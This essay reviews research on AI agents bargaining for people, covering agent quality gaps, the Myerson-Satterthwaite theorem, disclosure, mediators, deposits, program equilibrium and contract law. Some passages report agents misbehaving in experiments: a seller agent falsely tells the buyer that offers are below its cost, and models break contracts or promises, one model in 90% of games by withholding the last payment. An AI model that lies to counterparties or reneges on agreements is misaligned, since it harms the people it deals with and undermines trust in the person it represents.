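Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, ran such a comparison with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three over nine-turn games. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a swap could benefit both traders. In one game players could ask an AI adviser for suggestions, in another an AI coach commented on their proposals, and in a third they could hand their turn to an AI delegate. Groups gained significantly more only when they had the delegate. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but when people made the final decision, they changed or ignored its suggestions and returned to the trades they would have made anyway.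 Only 19% of participants liked the delegate best, compared with 44% for the adviser.

The delegates also helped people who weren't using one. Players without AI help gained 21.6% more when others in their group delegated, because the delegates made better offers. The opposite happened to people with Haiku in Project Deal. The rules of the game probably explain most of the difference. Players could swap chips in many different ways, so a good proposal often created value, while two agents bargaining over a second-hand bike are mostly dividing it.

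The chip game was easier for agents than representing a real person, because they knew exactly how much money each colour was worth. They did not have to find out what the person wanted, which is the hardest part. The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), in which people and language models made similar total gains, though they bargained in different ways. Part of the agents' advantage in the later experiment may therefore come from its prompts, which its designers tuned until the agents beat human players.

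Agents still miss much of the value available in a negotiation. In a rental negotiation, for example, a landlord may care most about a long lease and a tenant about the monthly rent, so a lower rent in return for a longer lease would suit both. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that agents could usually work out what the other side cared about but didn't use that knowledge to trade one concession for another. The result depended more on the opening offers and a general readiness to accommodate.

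Agents may have a further disadvantage when they bargain with people rather than with other agents. In a group bargaining experiment reported in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human offered about 3.3 points to opponents with the same label and about 2.4 to opponents labelled as AI. The gap was nearly as wide when the label described an AI bargaining on someone's behalf. In agreements between two players, a player earned about 7 pence more when labelled as human. The sums are tiny, but the experiment suggests that people bargain harder with someone's agent than with the person.

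### Would a free agent close the gap?

The agent quality gap is the difference in results between people with stronger and weaker agents. If better agents cost more, people with more money will get better terms on everything they buy and sell, and Project Deal suggests that the others may not notice. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay by Krier, proposes that governments or charities provide a basic agent to everyone who can't afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity, also suggests vouchers for agents, modelled on Swedish school vouchers, or an allowance of computing power for people to spend as they like. Krier argues that the cost to the public should be modest because the price of using an agent will approach zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours.

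Unlike a phone, which works just as well if somebody else buys a better one, your agent gets you a worse price when the other side's agent improves. Public defense is a closer comparison, because it guarantees every defendant a lawyer but not one as good as a rich defendant could hire.

The used book is worth $4 to its owner and $12 to a buyer. Suppose two equally good agents would settle on $8, and having the better agent moves the price by $2.50, about as much as in Project Deal. If the owner has a free basic agent and the buyer has a better one, the book sells for $5.50. She gains $1.50 and the buyer gains $6.50, leaving aside what the agents cost. If the government gives her a better agent next year and the buyer's agent improves by the same amount, the price is $5.50 again.

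She is still better off than she was without an agent, when the book stayed on her shelf. A basic agent can find a buyer, read the terms and refuse a deal that would lose money, however good the other side's agent is. Liang and Xu found that mid-tier models had almost stopped accepting loss-making contracts, which suggests that refusing bad deals doesn't require the best model. A simple check in the software could block most of the remaining bad deals. For people who now have no help, a free agent would be worth having even if it lost every negotiation over price.

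How much of the price gap remains depends on how fast the best agents improve. In Zhu, Sun and colleagues' results, moving a buyer from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one halved the overpayment against the same strong seller, so improving the free agent helps as long as the strongest agents don't improve too. Training may matter more than size. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) that learned by bargaining repeatedly and being scored on how much it gained. In tests it captured more than twice as much of the gain as far larger general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4. A public body could afford to run a model of that size, but so could any large retailer, which would have more negotiations to learn from and more money at stake.

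Krier expects competition to be the main check on agents, because people will leave those that serve them badly. That requires people to know when an agent has served them badly. A person who sells a bike for $38 doesn't know that a better agent would have got $65, and Project Deal's participants rated their deals as equally fair even with the other results available. Anthropic could measure the difference only because it ran the same market several times. A consumer organisation could do something similar by sending different agents to bargain for the same goods and publishing the prices they get.

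Krier would reserve the most generous support for things like voting, healthcare and schooling, and wouldn't extend it to small disputes such as who gets a parking space. That makes sense for parking, but most of the evidence for an agent quality gap comes from ordinary buying and selling, where the stakes vary widely. Paying 2% too much costs 20 cents on a $10 book and $6,000 on a $300,000 house. An allowance that people can save up and spend on a strong agent when they buy a house would protect them better than a basic agent for every purchase. For the book, a fixed price would work just as well, since a seller who doesn't haggle charges the same whichever agent the buyer uses.

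## Would costless bargaining be efficient?

Two agents can miss a profitable deal even when bargaining is free. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a set of experiments by Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues on how much agents should know about each other, includes an example. An item was worth $26.60 to the buyer and cost the seller $22.40, and each agent knew only its own side's figure. The buyer's agent offered $23.30, then $25, then $26. Each time, the seller's agent falsely replied that the offer was below its cost, and it rejected the $26 offer in the last message. In its private notes, it had calculated that $25 would bring a profit of $2.60 and had decided to push for more.

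One conversation, picked as an illustration, doesn't show how often agents lose deals this way. But the seller's agent had a sensible motive, because a buyer who believes the cost is high will offer more, and that motive is just as strong when messages are free.

### One owner, one buyer, one object

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this motive can prevent worthwhile sales. An owner and a buyer each know what an object is worth to them, but know only the range in which the other's value lies. The two ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that the buyer values the object more. Either can stay away if they expect to lose by taking part. No outsider adds money, so the owner receives exactly what the buyer pays. Under these conditions, the owner and buyer will not reach a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than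 the owner does, "no matter what the rules of their bargaining game might be".

The proof can cover every way of bargaining, even those not yet invented, because of the revelation principle. Suppose two people haggle by any method, and each has worked out their best plan for every value the object might have to them. They give both plans to a computer, which privately asks each person for their value, plays the plans against each other and announces the result. Neither person gains by reporting a false value, because their plan already includes any bluffing that helps them. So a computer that people answer honestly can achieve anything that haggling can. Myerson and Satterthwaite then had to show only that no such computer makes every worthwhile sale. Such a computer is close to a pair of perfect personal agents, each fully informed by its principal and bargaining at no cost.

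However, getting honest answers takes money. A buyer has no reason to understate his value if the figure he gives doesn't affect the price he pays. One way to arrange this is to charge the buyer the owner's figure and pay the owner the buyer's figure. For the used book, the buyer would pay $4 and the owner would receive $12. Both would answer honestly, but somebody would have to provide the $8 difference, which is the whole gain from trade. An entry fee could cover it, but then people who expected to gain little would stay away.

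### What the best bargaining achieves

In the standard example, the owner and the buyer each value an object at between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here that range is scaled to $0 to $100. The buyer values the object more in half of all pairs. If it were sold in every one of those pairs, the average gain across all pairs, including those with no sale, would be one-sixth of the range, or $16.67.

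Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson (1983) studied a simple game for this case. The buyer and the owner name prices at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the owner's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Suppose a buyer with a value of $70 faces an owner who always names her true value. If he names $70, he gains $12.25 on average. If he names $46.67, he misses some trades but pays less in the rest, and his average gain rises to $16.33.

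The owner has the same temptation, so each allows for the other's exaggeration. In the resulting equilibrium, neither can do better by changing plan. The buyer names two-thirds of his value plus $8.33, and the owner names two-thirds of hers plus $25. If the object is worth $40 to her and $60 to him, she names $51.67 and he names $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $20. If it is worth $70 to him, he names $55 and they trade at $53.33.

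A sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least $25, a quarter of the range. This happens in 9 pairs out of 32, while a sale would be efficient in 16. The sales gain $50 on average, or $14.06 when averaged over all pairs, which is 84% of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary, unsubsidised rules do better. In the experiment of Erdogan and colleagues, where figures ran from $20 to $100, the same rules would require a gap of $20, and the failed deal had a gap of $4.20.

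The theorem already assumes that bargaining takes no time or effort, so an agent that can exchange a thousand offers a second still faces the 84% limit. The best rules miss 7 of every 16 worthwhile sales, but those sales would have gained an average of only about $12 each.

| Rule, for values between $0 and $100 | Share of pairs that trade | Average gain per pair | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
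| Every worthwhile sale, with a subsidy of $16.67 per pair | 50% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Best voluntary bargaining without a subsidy | 28% | $14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | 25% | $12.50 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | 12.5% | $8.33 | 50% |

A fixed price gives nobody a reason to lie, and here it does nearly as well as the best bargaining. Haggling adds at most $1.56 per pair, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that on average. Agents could bring the cost that low. Fixed prices also do fairly well for other ranges of value. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that they lose at most half of the possible gain whenever the median value among owners is below the median among buyers.

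Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the possible gain, more than 84%, but only the buyer in their negotiations had private information. The theorem applies only when both sides have private information. If everybody knows what the object is worth to the owner, offering it to the buyer at that price produces every worthwhile sale.

### What follows for Coase

Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argued that people who are free to bargain may still miss the efficient result when they know too little about each other. This matters because some economists had taken the Coase theorem as a reason for governments to let people settle things themselves.

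Suppose the owner's value in the example still lies between $0 and $100, but the buyer's lies between $50 and $150. An official who knows nothing about the two people and orders every object handed over would produce an average gain of $50. Myerson and Satterthwaite's formula puts the average gain from the best voluntary bargaining at about $47.30. The official does better on average despite making the wrong decision in one case in eight, but some owners who would never have agreed are left worse off. With the original ranges, the same order would produce no gain on average, so the official doesn't always do better than bargaining.

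Krier's essay is the fullest optimistic reply, though it doesn't discuss Myerson and Satterthwaite. Krier argues that critics of Coase overlook the new institutions that AI could make practical. People could privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and zero-knowledge proofs, a form of cryptography that proves a statement true without revealing anything else, could protect their data. Such a proof could keep the book owner's $4 minimum secret, but if she entered $9 instead, it couldn't show that her real minimum was $4. Krier expects people to be honest because overstating a minimum risks losing the deal without raising the payment. That holds when one person's figure doesn't affect the price, but a single owner's figure usually does affect it when she faces a single buyer.

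Shahidi and colleagues are more cautious. They expect agents to make it easy to learn people's preferences, which would make new kinds of markets practical, but they warn that the results could still be worse than they need to be if some parties have more information than others.

### More buyers and sellers

Agents might do better by changing one of the theorem's premises. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) lists what a market designer can give up: some worthwhile sales, a balanced budget, voluntary participation or truthfulness. Giving up truthfulness doesn't help, because the revelation principle covers dishonest bargaining too. Aldridge's example of giving it up is posted prices, but a posted price of $50 captured only 75% of the gain above.

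The most promising change is to have more people trading. Suppose three buyers value a book at $12, $10 and $7, and three owners value their copies at $3, $4 and $6. Three sales would produce a total gain of $16. In a simple version of a rule that McAfee published in 1992, the organiser cancels the least valuable sale, between the $7 buyer and the $6 owner, and uses their figures as prices. The other two buyers pay $7 each and the other two owners receive $6 each. No trader's own figure sets the price they pay or receive, so traders do best by reporting their true values. The rule loses $1 of the $16 gain. With a hundred traders on each side, the loss would be trivial.

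Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, cite many proofs that the inefficiency disappears as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. They also found that trade between only two people can be efficient when each person's private information has little effect on their preferences. This result drops Myerson and Satterthwaite's assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have.

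Agents could therefore reduce the damage from private information, as well as help people find better partners, by making search easier. A person selling a bike could have bids from forty buyers by the evening. Search helps less when people can't easily switch partners. Two neighbours who share a fence can only bargain with each other, and a tenant renewing a lease would have to move to get another landlord.

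### Proving a fact

If private information prevents an efficient deal, agents could reveal some of it by passing on records of a car's repairs, a tenant's rent payments or a rival bid that other people hold. But nobody holds a record of the most a buyer would pay. Even the written instructions to the buyer's agent may not reveal it, because a buyer who knows the seller will read them can write down a lower limit.

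Where proof is possible, refusing to give it also reveals information. Suppose three cars look the same, but one needs no repairs, one needs $1,000 of work and one needs $2,000. A buyer who sees no paperwork deducts the average, $1,000. The owner of the sound car shows its service record to avoid the deduction. Buyers then deduct $1,500 for each of the other two, so the owner of the middle car shows its record as well, and buyers can infer that the third needs $2,000 of work. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981.

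Unravelling is good for car buyers but harder on people who withhold information for reasons unrelated to the deal, such as a tenant who doesn't want a landlord reading her bank statements. Today a landlord may accept that finding the papers is a nuisance. Once an agent can supply proof in a second, she loses that excuse, and her refusal suggests that her finances are poor.

Disclosure also affects how people divide the gain. In four-message negotiations between GPT-5.1 agents, Erdogan and colleagues told both sides either exact figures or only that a profitable price existed. Exact figures raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the agreements became far less even. Their average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. A 70–30 split scores 0.84 and a 94–6 split 0.23.

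The agent that moved first took most of the gain. When the talks allowed only an offer and an answer, fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the gain if they made the offer and 0.4% if they answered it. Allowing six messages made the split more even for most models, because the second agent could make its own offer, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they started.

Whether the weaker party loses by disclosing therefore depends on what would have happened without disclosure. Erdogan and colleagues also paired different models. When the possible gain was $15 or less, exact figures improved the score for every pairing, counting failed talks as zero. When the gain was above $35, the score fell for all three pairings that included GPT-5.1. This fits the theory, in which secrecy mainly prevents deals with little to gain. A seller whose deal would have failed loses nothing by revealing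 her cost, while one who expected half of a large gain could lose most of it.

Full knowledge didn't guarantee efficiency either. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, agents that knew only how the traders ranked captured 94.6% of the possible gain with Claude Opus 5.5 and 97.4% with Grok 4.7. When the agents knew everyone's exact figures, sellers asked for more, buyers offered less and many good trades fell through, so the results dropped to 64.1% and 62.1%. The agents ran on a low reasoning setting, and agents that reasoned more might overreach less.

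Disclosing priorities may be safer than disclosing limits. When agents swapped two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol reached 97.7% of the maximum gain if each side knew which good the other preferred, and 90.8% if each knew the other's exact values. With ten kinds of goods, which allowed many more possible swaps, knowing exact values helped nine of the ten models. An agent can usually say that a tenant cares more about a long lease than about parking without revealing the highest rent she would pay.

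Sellers could also prove facts about their own conduct, such as that their software didn't use a buyer's browsing history to set a price. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) concludes that such evidence can distinguish real restraint from promises, but only within a clearly defined boundary. Proof about one pricing program doesn't cover a second program that the seller didn't mention.

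### Telling only a mediator

A mediator could hear both sides' figures and keep them secret. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with a third copy of the same model, which proposed one swap that each side could accept or refuse. When the mediator knew both sides' exact values, the results came close to the maximum. When it knew only their rankings or less, the agents did better by talking to each other.

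However, the researchers gave the mediator the true values, and in real life it would have to ask for them. The computer in the revelation principle is already a perfectly trustworthy mediator, so the theorem applies to mediators too. A mediator can at best reach the 84%, and to do so it must sometimes refuse a sale that both people want, such as when the owner reports $40 and the buyer reports $60. If it allows such sales, owners will learn to overstate their values and buyers to understate theirs. Software can keep to such a rule more easily than a person can, but it can't stop the two from meeting afterwards and trying again.

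A mediator that charges a fee may do much worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated that a profit-maximizing broker who controls the trade arranges a sale only when the gap is at least $50, so only one pair in eight trades. The broker keeps half of the $8.33 average gain, leaving the owner and the buyer $4.17 between them, compared with $14.06 under the best rules.

### Looking and then forgetting

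People also hold back information because the other side can keep it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in the sale of information. A buyer can't judge a report without reading it, and once he has read it he has no need to pay. An AI agent could read the report, decide whether to buy it and then delete what it read.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market of this kind from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, sellers' agents sent priced passages, and the software erased every passage the buyer's agent didn't buy. When agents could read passages before buying instead of seeing only the titles, they were more likely to buy only the passage that answered the question, by 17 percentage points for GPT-4, 18 for Llama 2 and about 5 for GPT-3.5. Newer models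 probably judge passages better. The marketplace controlled the agents' memories, so sellers had to trust whoever ran it.

An agent may also need advice on whether a passage is good, and that advice can itself be for sale. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the idea to this case by letting an agent inspect information about its purchases, then information about that information, and so on.

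Forgetting helps less when people haggle over a price. Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that people would share more in a negotiation if nobody could use the information afterwards. That would protect the book's owner from the next buyer, but the present buyer would still know, when he made his offer, that she would take $4. So she would have good reason to tell even her own agent that her minimum was $9.

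Schlegel and Sun also show that a party can profit from forgetting, using an example they credit to Wei Dai. A pharmacist offers the same customer a pill on each of two days. The most the customer would pay is the same both days and is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. A pharmacist who remembers the customer charges $30 on the first day, then $60 if the customer bought and $30 if not. Knowing this, customers who would pay less than $60 don't buy on the first day, and the pharmacist earns $45 on average. A pharmacist who can't remember the customer charges $50 each day and earns $50 on average. But the customer's average gain falls from $32.50 to $25, so if the pills cost the pharmacist nothing, their combined gain falls from $77.50 to $75.

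In another of their examples, a carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug that is worth $2,000 to him, and a buyer who would pay $12,000 offers $4,000. If the buyer visibly makes himself unable to remember how long they have been arguing, the seller sees no point in waiting him out and accepts the $4,000. The deal is quick, but the buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 gain. This assumes that only the buyer can forget. If the seller could too, both might refuse to move. Hadfield and Koh saw the same danger in a contest for the toughest agent.

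All of this depends on the agent actually forgetting what it saw, and a program can easily keep a hidden copy. Schlegel and Sun propose running agents in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that the computer's owner can't read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which lets the other side check what code is running. But researchers have found ways to infer protected data from such hardware, for example by timing how it uses memory. That risk matters less to a publisher letting an agent read a $10 article than to an inventor showing an unpatented design to a large competitor.

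## Can agents make agreements that hold?

Two agents can settle the price of a used book in seconds, but the buyer gains nothing if he pays and the owner never posts it. For an agreement to hold, someone has to be able to check whether its terms were met, so "post the book by Friday" works better than "post it soon". Someone also has to notice when a party breaks the terms, and that party has to face a penalty, which can be smaller when the checking is better.

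### How large does a deposit have to be?

Suppose a decorator agrees to give a wall two coats of paint. Skipping the second coat would save him $30 in paint and time, and the homeowner would notice half the time. If he leaves a deposit that he loses when caught, cheating loses him half the deposit on average, so a $60 deposit cancels the $30 gain. In general, a deposit deters cheating when the deposit times the probability of detection is at least the gain from cheating.

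Now suppose the decorator has to photograph the wall after each coat, and the homeowner's agent compares the pictures. If that raises detection to 90%, a deposit of about $33 is enough. A decorator with ten jobs under way would have to tie up $333 instead of $600, which could determine whether a small business can offer deposits at all.

Mistaken accusations raise the required deposit again. If the agent also reports a missing coat in 10% of the jobs where the decorator painted both, cheating raises his chance of losing the deposit by only 80 percentage points, from 10% to 90%. The deposit then has to be $37.50, and an honest decorator loses an average of $3.75 per job, which he will add to his price. A homeowner who keeps forfeited deposits also has a reason to claim that a coat is missing, so a neutral party should hold the money.

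Most decorators paint the second coat without any deposit, because they take pride in the work or want her to hire them again. AI agents may be less likely to keep an agreement. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three models on a simulated catering contract in which weeks of payment alternated with weeks of delivery. Each model dealt with a scripted partner that kept to the contract until the model broke it, then stopped dealing. There was no other penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the customer, broke the contract in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, the three models broke it in 16% to 42% of games, and they were no more reliable when the contract was easier to fulfil.

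The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own payoff. When the researchers also told the agents not to break the contract first, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. The agents' payoffs fell too, and suppliers earned clearly less than a simple program that always honoured the contract unless the other side cheated. So these instructions reduce breaches, but they also reduce the payoff of the principal who gives them, and the other side can't see whether he has given them.

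A deposit would solve the customer's case more directly. After the last delivery, the threat to stop dealing no longer deters the customer from withholding payment. But both sides can see whether a payment arrived, so a missed payment is certain to be detected, and a deposit equal to the last payment is enough to deter it.

### Contracts that agents write for themselves

In *Project Deal*, the people the agents represented met to hand over the goods. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents must rely on each other's promises, and whether they do better if they can write a contract that software carries out.

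The test is a board game for two agents. Both start in one corner of a 4×4 board and try to reach the opposite corner. The squares between are red or blue, and entering one uses up a chip of the same colour. One player holds 14 red chips and the other 14 blue. Each also has two green chips for the corners. Players score only if they reach the goal, earning 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over. Together they can score at most 140.

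In the main version, the players can't swap chips. They can only promise to pay when the other enters a square of their colour, and they can break the promise when payment is due. A player who no longer needs help has little reason to pay, like the customer who has already received all the food.

The researchers used 80 boards. On 20 of them each player could finish alone, and on another 20 neither could finish without two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player could finish alone and the blue player needed help. Before the first move, the agents could negotiate one of three kinds of contract:

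- **A list of squares.** The players agree which squares each will pay for, and software takes the chips automatically. A player who has run out of chips when a payment falls due scores zero.
- **A conversation.** The players negotiate over the same squares, but nobody writes a list. At every move another language model, the judge, rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that move.
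- **A share of the points.** Each player can promise the other some of the 20 points for finishing, and software transfers them at the end.

Six models from 2025 played, each against a copy of itself. The table gives averages over all the models and boards.

| Contract | Both players finish | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Separate promises broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% | 32% |
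| Share of the points | 62% | 78% | 30% |
| Conversation | 57% | 75% | 33% |
| List of squares | 79% | 89% | 29% |

Only the list of squares clearly helped. It helped because the agents needed 38% fewer promises outside it. It didn't make them more trustworthy, since they still broke 29% of the promises they made outside the list. A contract adds little when neither side has to wait for the other. In a version of the game where players could swap chips on the spot, the list raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%.

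The conversation contract failed because agents behaved as if a partial agreement were a complete one. The judge was wrong about only 3 of the 1,155 moves it approved, but on the boards where each player needed the other, both finished in just 46% of games, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with the list. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares the players needed between them in each game, so they had to arrange the rest as they went along. Agents with a conversation contract proposed fewer than half as many further deals as agents with a list. When they refused to trade, they gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time, against 74% for agents with a list.

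On the boards where only the blue player needed help, the blue player scored 68% more with the list than without a contract, while the red player scored about the same. Only 6% of those boards ended with both players scoring more than they could have alone. A contract that shared points let the stronger player ask for points in return, but in 39% of cases the points went entirely to one side. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's position, the stronger player negotiated a net 12.9 points instead of 5.1. Disclosure also shifted the split toward one side in experiments by Erdogan and colleagues.

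The models are old, and most played each board only once. A more lasting limit is that the software could see every move and take every chip. Software can also track and transfer money and digital files, but no program can check by itself that a decorator has painted a wall.

### Programs that read each other

A different approach tries to avoid deposits and outside enforcement. Suppose two strangers want to swap books by post. Each book is worth $4 to its owner and $10 to the other person, so both gain $6 if both send. If only one person sends a book, the sender loses $4 and the other gains $10. Whatever the other person does, keeping your book leaves you $4 better off, so two purely selfish people both keep their books and gain nothing. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

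Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* how people can escape this problem if they act through computer programs that can read each other's text. Each person submits a program that sends the book if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise keeps the book. When both submit this program, both books are sent. If one person submits anything else, the other's program keeps its book, and the person who deviated gets at most $0 instead of $6. Neither can do better by changing programs, so cooperation is stable even between strangers who will never meet again. Tennenholtz also proved that the same method can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least as much as they would get if the others tried to minimize that player's payoff.

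A program that cooperates only with identical programs will refuse if the other has even one extra line. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of two programs, one in C++ and one in Python, that would refuse to cooperate even if they followed the same rule. Programs could instead try to work out what each other's code does, but Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament where this went so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Mathematical proofs that the other side will cooperate have worked for programs built for the purpose, but Glass considers them hopeless for ordinary programs, which an opponent may have written to mislead.

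Language models have made it easier to predict what a program will do from its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, even with the strategies' names hidden. But those strategies were short programs, whereas a personal agent's behaviour comes from billions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can read its intentions from them. The person it acts for may also not want others to inspect it, because its instructions may include the lowest price she would accept.

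Glass replaced the code with strategies in plain English. In each round, one player read the other's strategy and either split a sum of money or kept it all, with Claude Opus 4.6 applying the written rules. Sharing only with players who would share in return scored highest of nine strategies, and always keeping the money scored lowest. This helps real agents only if the published strategy controls what the agent does, because a cheat could publish a generous strategy and follow a selfish one.

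Tennenholtz's idea still works on a smaller scale. Two agents can keep their workings private and both sign one short program that handles only the exchange, such as "release the payment and the file when both have arrived". Wyse and colleagues' list of squares is a contract of that kind.

### Proving the point in dispute

Attestation is a way to check that an agent follows the rule its principal published. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* separates proof of what an agent observed from proof of which rule it followed.

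Suppose a car dealer promises that its pricing agent will always leave the buyer 20% of a car's value. The agent has seen the service records, estimates that a car is worth $10,000 and asks $8,000. The buyer's agent also requires 20% of the value for the buyer, but it hasn't seen the records and estimates $9,000, so it won't pay more than $7,200. They don't trade, even though both sides apply the same rule and the dealer has kept its promise.

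Verification can restore a trade only when it covers the point in dispute. Here the two sides disagree about the value of the car, so proof that the dealer's agent followed the 20% rule would not help. Proof of what the agent saw in the service records could raise the buyer's estimate to $10,000 and its limit to $8,000, and the sale would go through. In another case, the buyer's agent might accept the value but suspect that the dealer raised the price after looking at the buyer's browsing history. The service records would not settle that dispute, and the dealer would have to prove which rule its software ran.

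When an agent can prove which rule it follows, people may instruct their own agents differently. In a numerical example in the same paper, a buyer who can't check the seller's rule tells her agent to insist on keeping at least 25% of the value, and the seller prices as aggressively as it can. If the seller can prove that it follows a restrained rule, the buyer asks for only 5%, and the seller's payoff rises by about 29% before the cost of the proof. The numbers were chosen to show that this can happen. Proof can also work against the buyer, since evidence that the seller has good reason to think a car is valuable can justify a higher price. No proof can establish that the seller's estimate is correct or that its rule is fair.

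### Identity, reputation and escrow

A good reputation works like a deposit, but no money has to be handed over. If the decorator expects five more jobs from the homeowner's friends and earns $12 on each, he has $60 at stake, exactly enough to deter him from skipping a coat if he has a 50% chance of being caught. Customers punish sellers they feel have treated them badly. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on people who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months.

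Reputation deters cheating only if the next customer can recognize the cheat. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and delete AI agents at will, so an agent's own record may mean little. In the pricing model, a seller that holds back to protect a relationship stops doing so once it can reset its identity. The record therefore has to belong to the principal, and starting again under a new name has to be expensive. One way to make it expensive is to ask newcomers for the full $60 deposit and reduce it as they complete jobs without complaint. Honest newcomers have to put down the full deposit too, because nobody can tell them from cheats who have just changed their names.

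The other side also needs to know that the agent's user authorised the deal. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign one record of what they want to buy and another of what is in the basket, separately from the payment. A shop can check both before shipping. The records prove what the user authorised, but not that she understood it.

Escrow protects both sides of a sale between strangers. A third party holds the buyer's money and releases it when the goods arrive, so the seller knows the money exists and the buyer knows the seller can't disappear with it. They can still argue about what arrived, because a tracking number proves that the parcel reached the right address but not that the right book was inside. Fees also matter for small sales, since a $3 fee would take more than a third of the $8 gain from the used book.

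ARIA is trying to develop the missing pieces through its Scaling Trust research programme. In his thesis for the programme, Obadia imagines agents that "mobilise, negotiate, and verify" for people both online and in the physical world, and he writes that AI is already collapsing transaction costs. There is much less evidence of this for enforcement than for search and bargaining, and checking is hardest in the physical world.

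### Does the deal bind the person?

If the parties can't settle a dispute themselves, a court may have to decide whether a deal between two programs is a contract at all. In most of the United States, it can be. Forty-nine states and the District of Columbia have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and New York has its own law on electronic signatures. Massachusetts's version of one of the Act's rules, published by the Massachusetts General Court as *Section 14*, lets agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. This partly answers Bryan's question about 20,000-page contracts, because not having read the terms doesn't by itself free a person from them.

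The United Nations' Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) proposes similar rules for other countries, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Under Article 5, a court can't reject a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, an automated system's actions count as those of the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. A surprising result alone doesn't change whose actions they are.

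Article 8 makes an exception for some unexpected actions by agents. Suppose a woman tells her agent to order 5 boxes of printer paper and it orders 500. The seller can't hold her to the order if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for 500 boxes to a small flat ought to make the seller suspicious. If the agent instead buys 5 boxes at twice the usual price, she will probably have to pay. The parties can also agree to drop the exception, so a seller could try to remove it in its standard terms.

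American law has a different safeguard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that individuals may be able to cancel a deal made through an agent if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, even one of their own. Sellers can protect themselves by asking the buyer to confirm each order. Confirmation is sensible for a holiday, but for a $12 book it adds back some of the effort the agent was supposed to save.

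PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that existing US law can't hold an AI wallet responsible when something goes wrong. Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the standard American summary of agency law, reaches a similar conclusion in an article that Mik reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026). She treats an AI agent as a tool of its user and not as a legal agent, whatever its makers call it. Someone represented by a human agent can sometimes escape a deal by showing that the agent had no authority to make it, but the user of a tool would find that harder to argue.

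Courts have also held the people and companies behind the software responsible. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and rejected the idea that the bot was a separate legal entity, according to LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*. In September 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled that a person who directs an agent to a password-protected website is the one who accesses it, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). This ruling also attributes an agent's action to the person directing it, but it concerned access to websites and doesn't settle who is liable under a contract.

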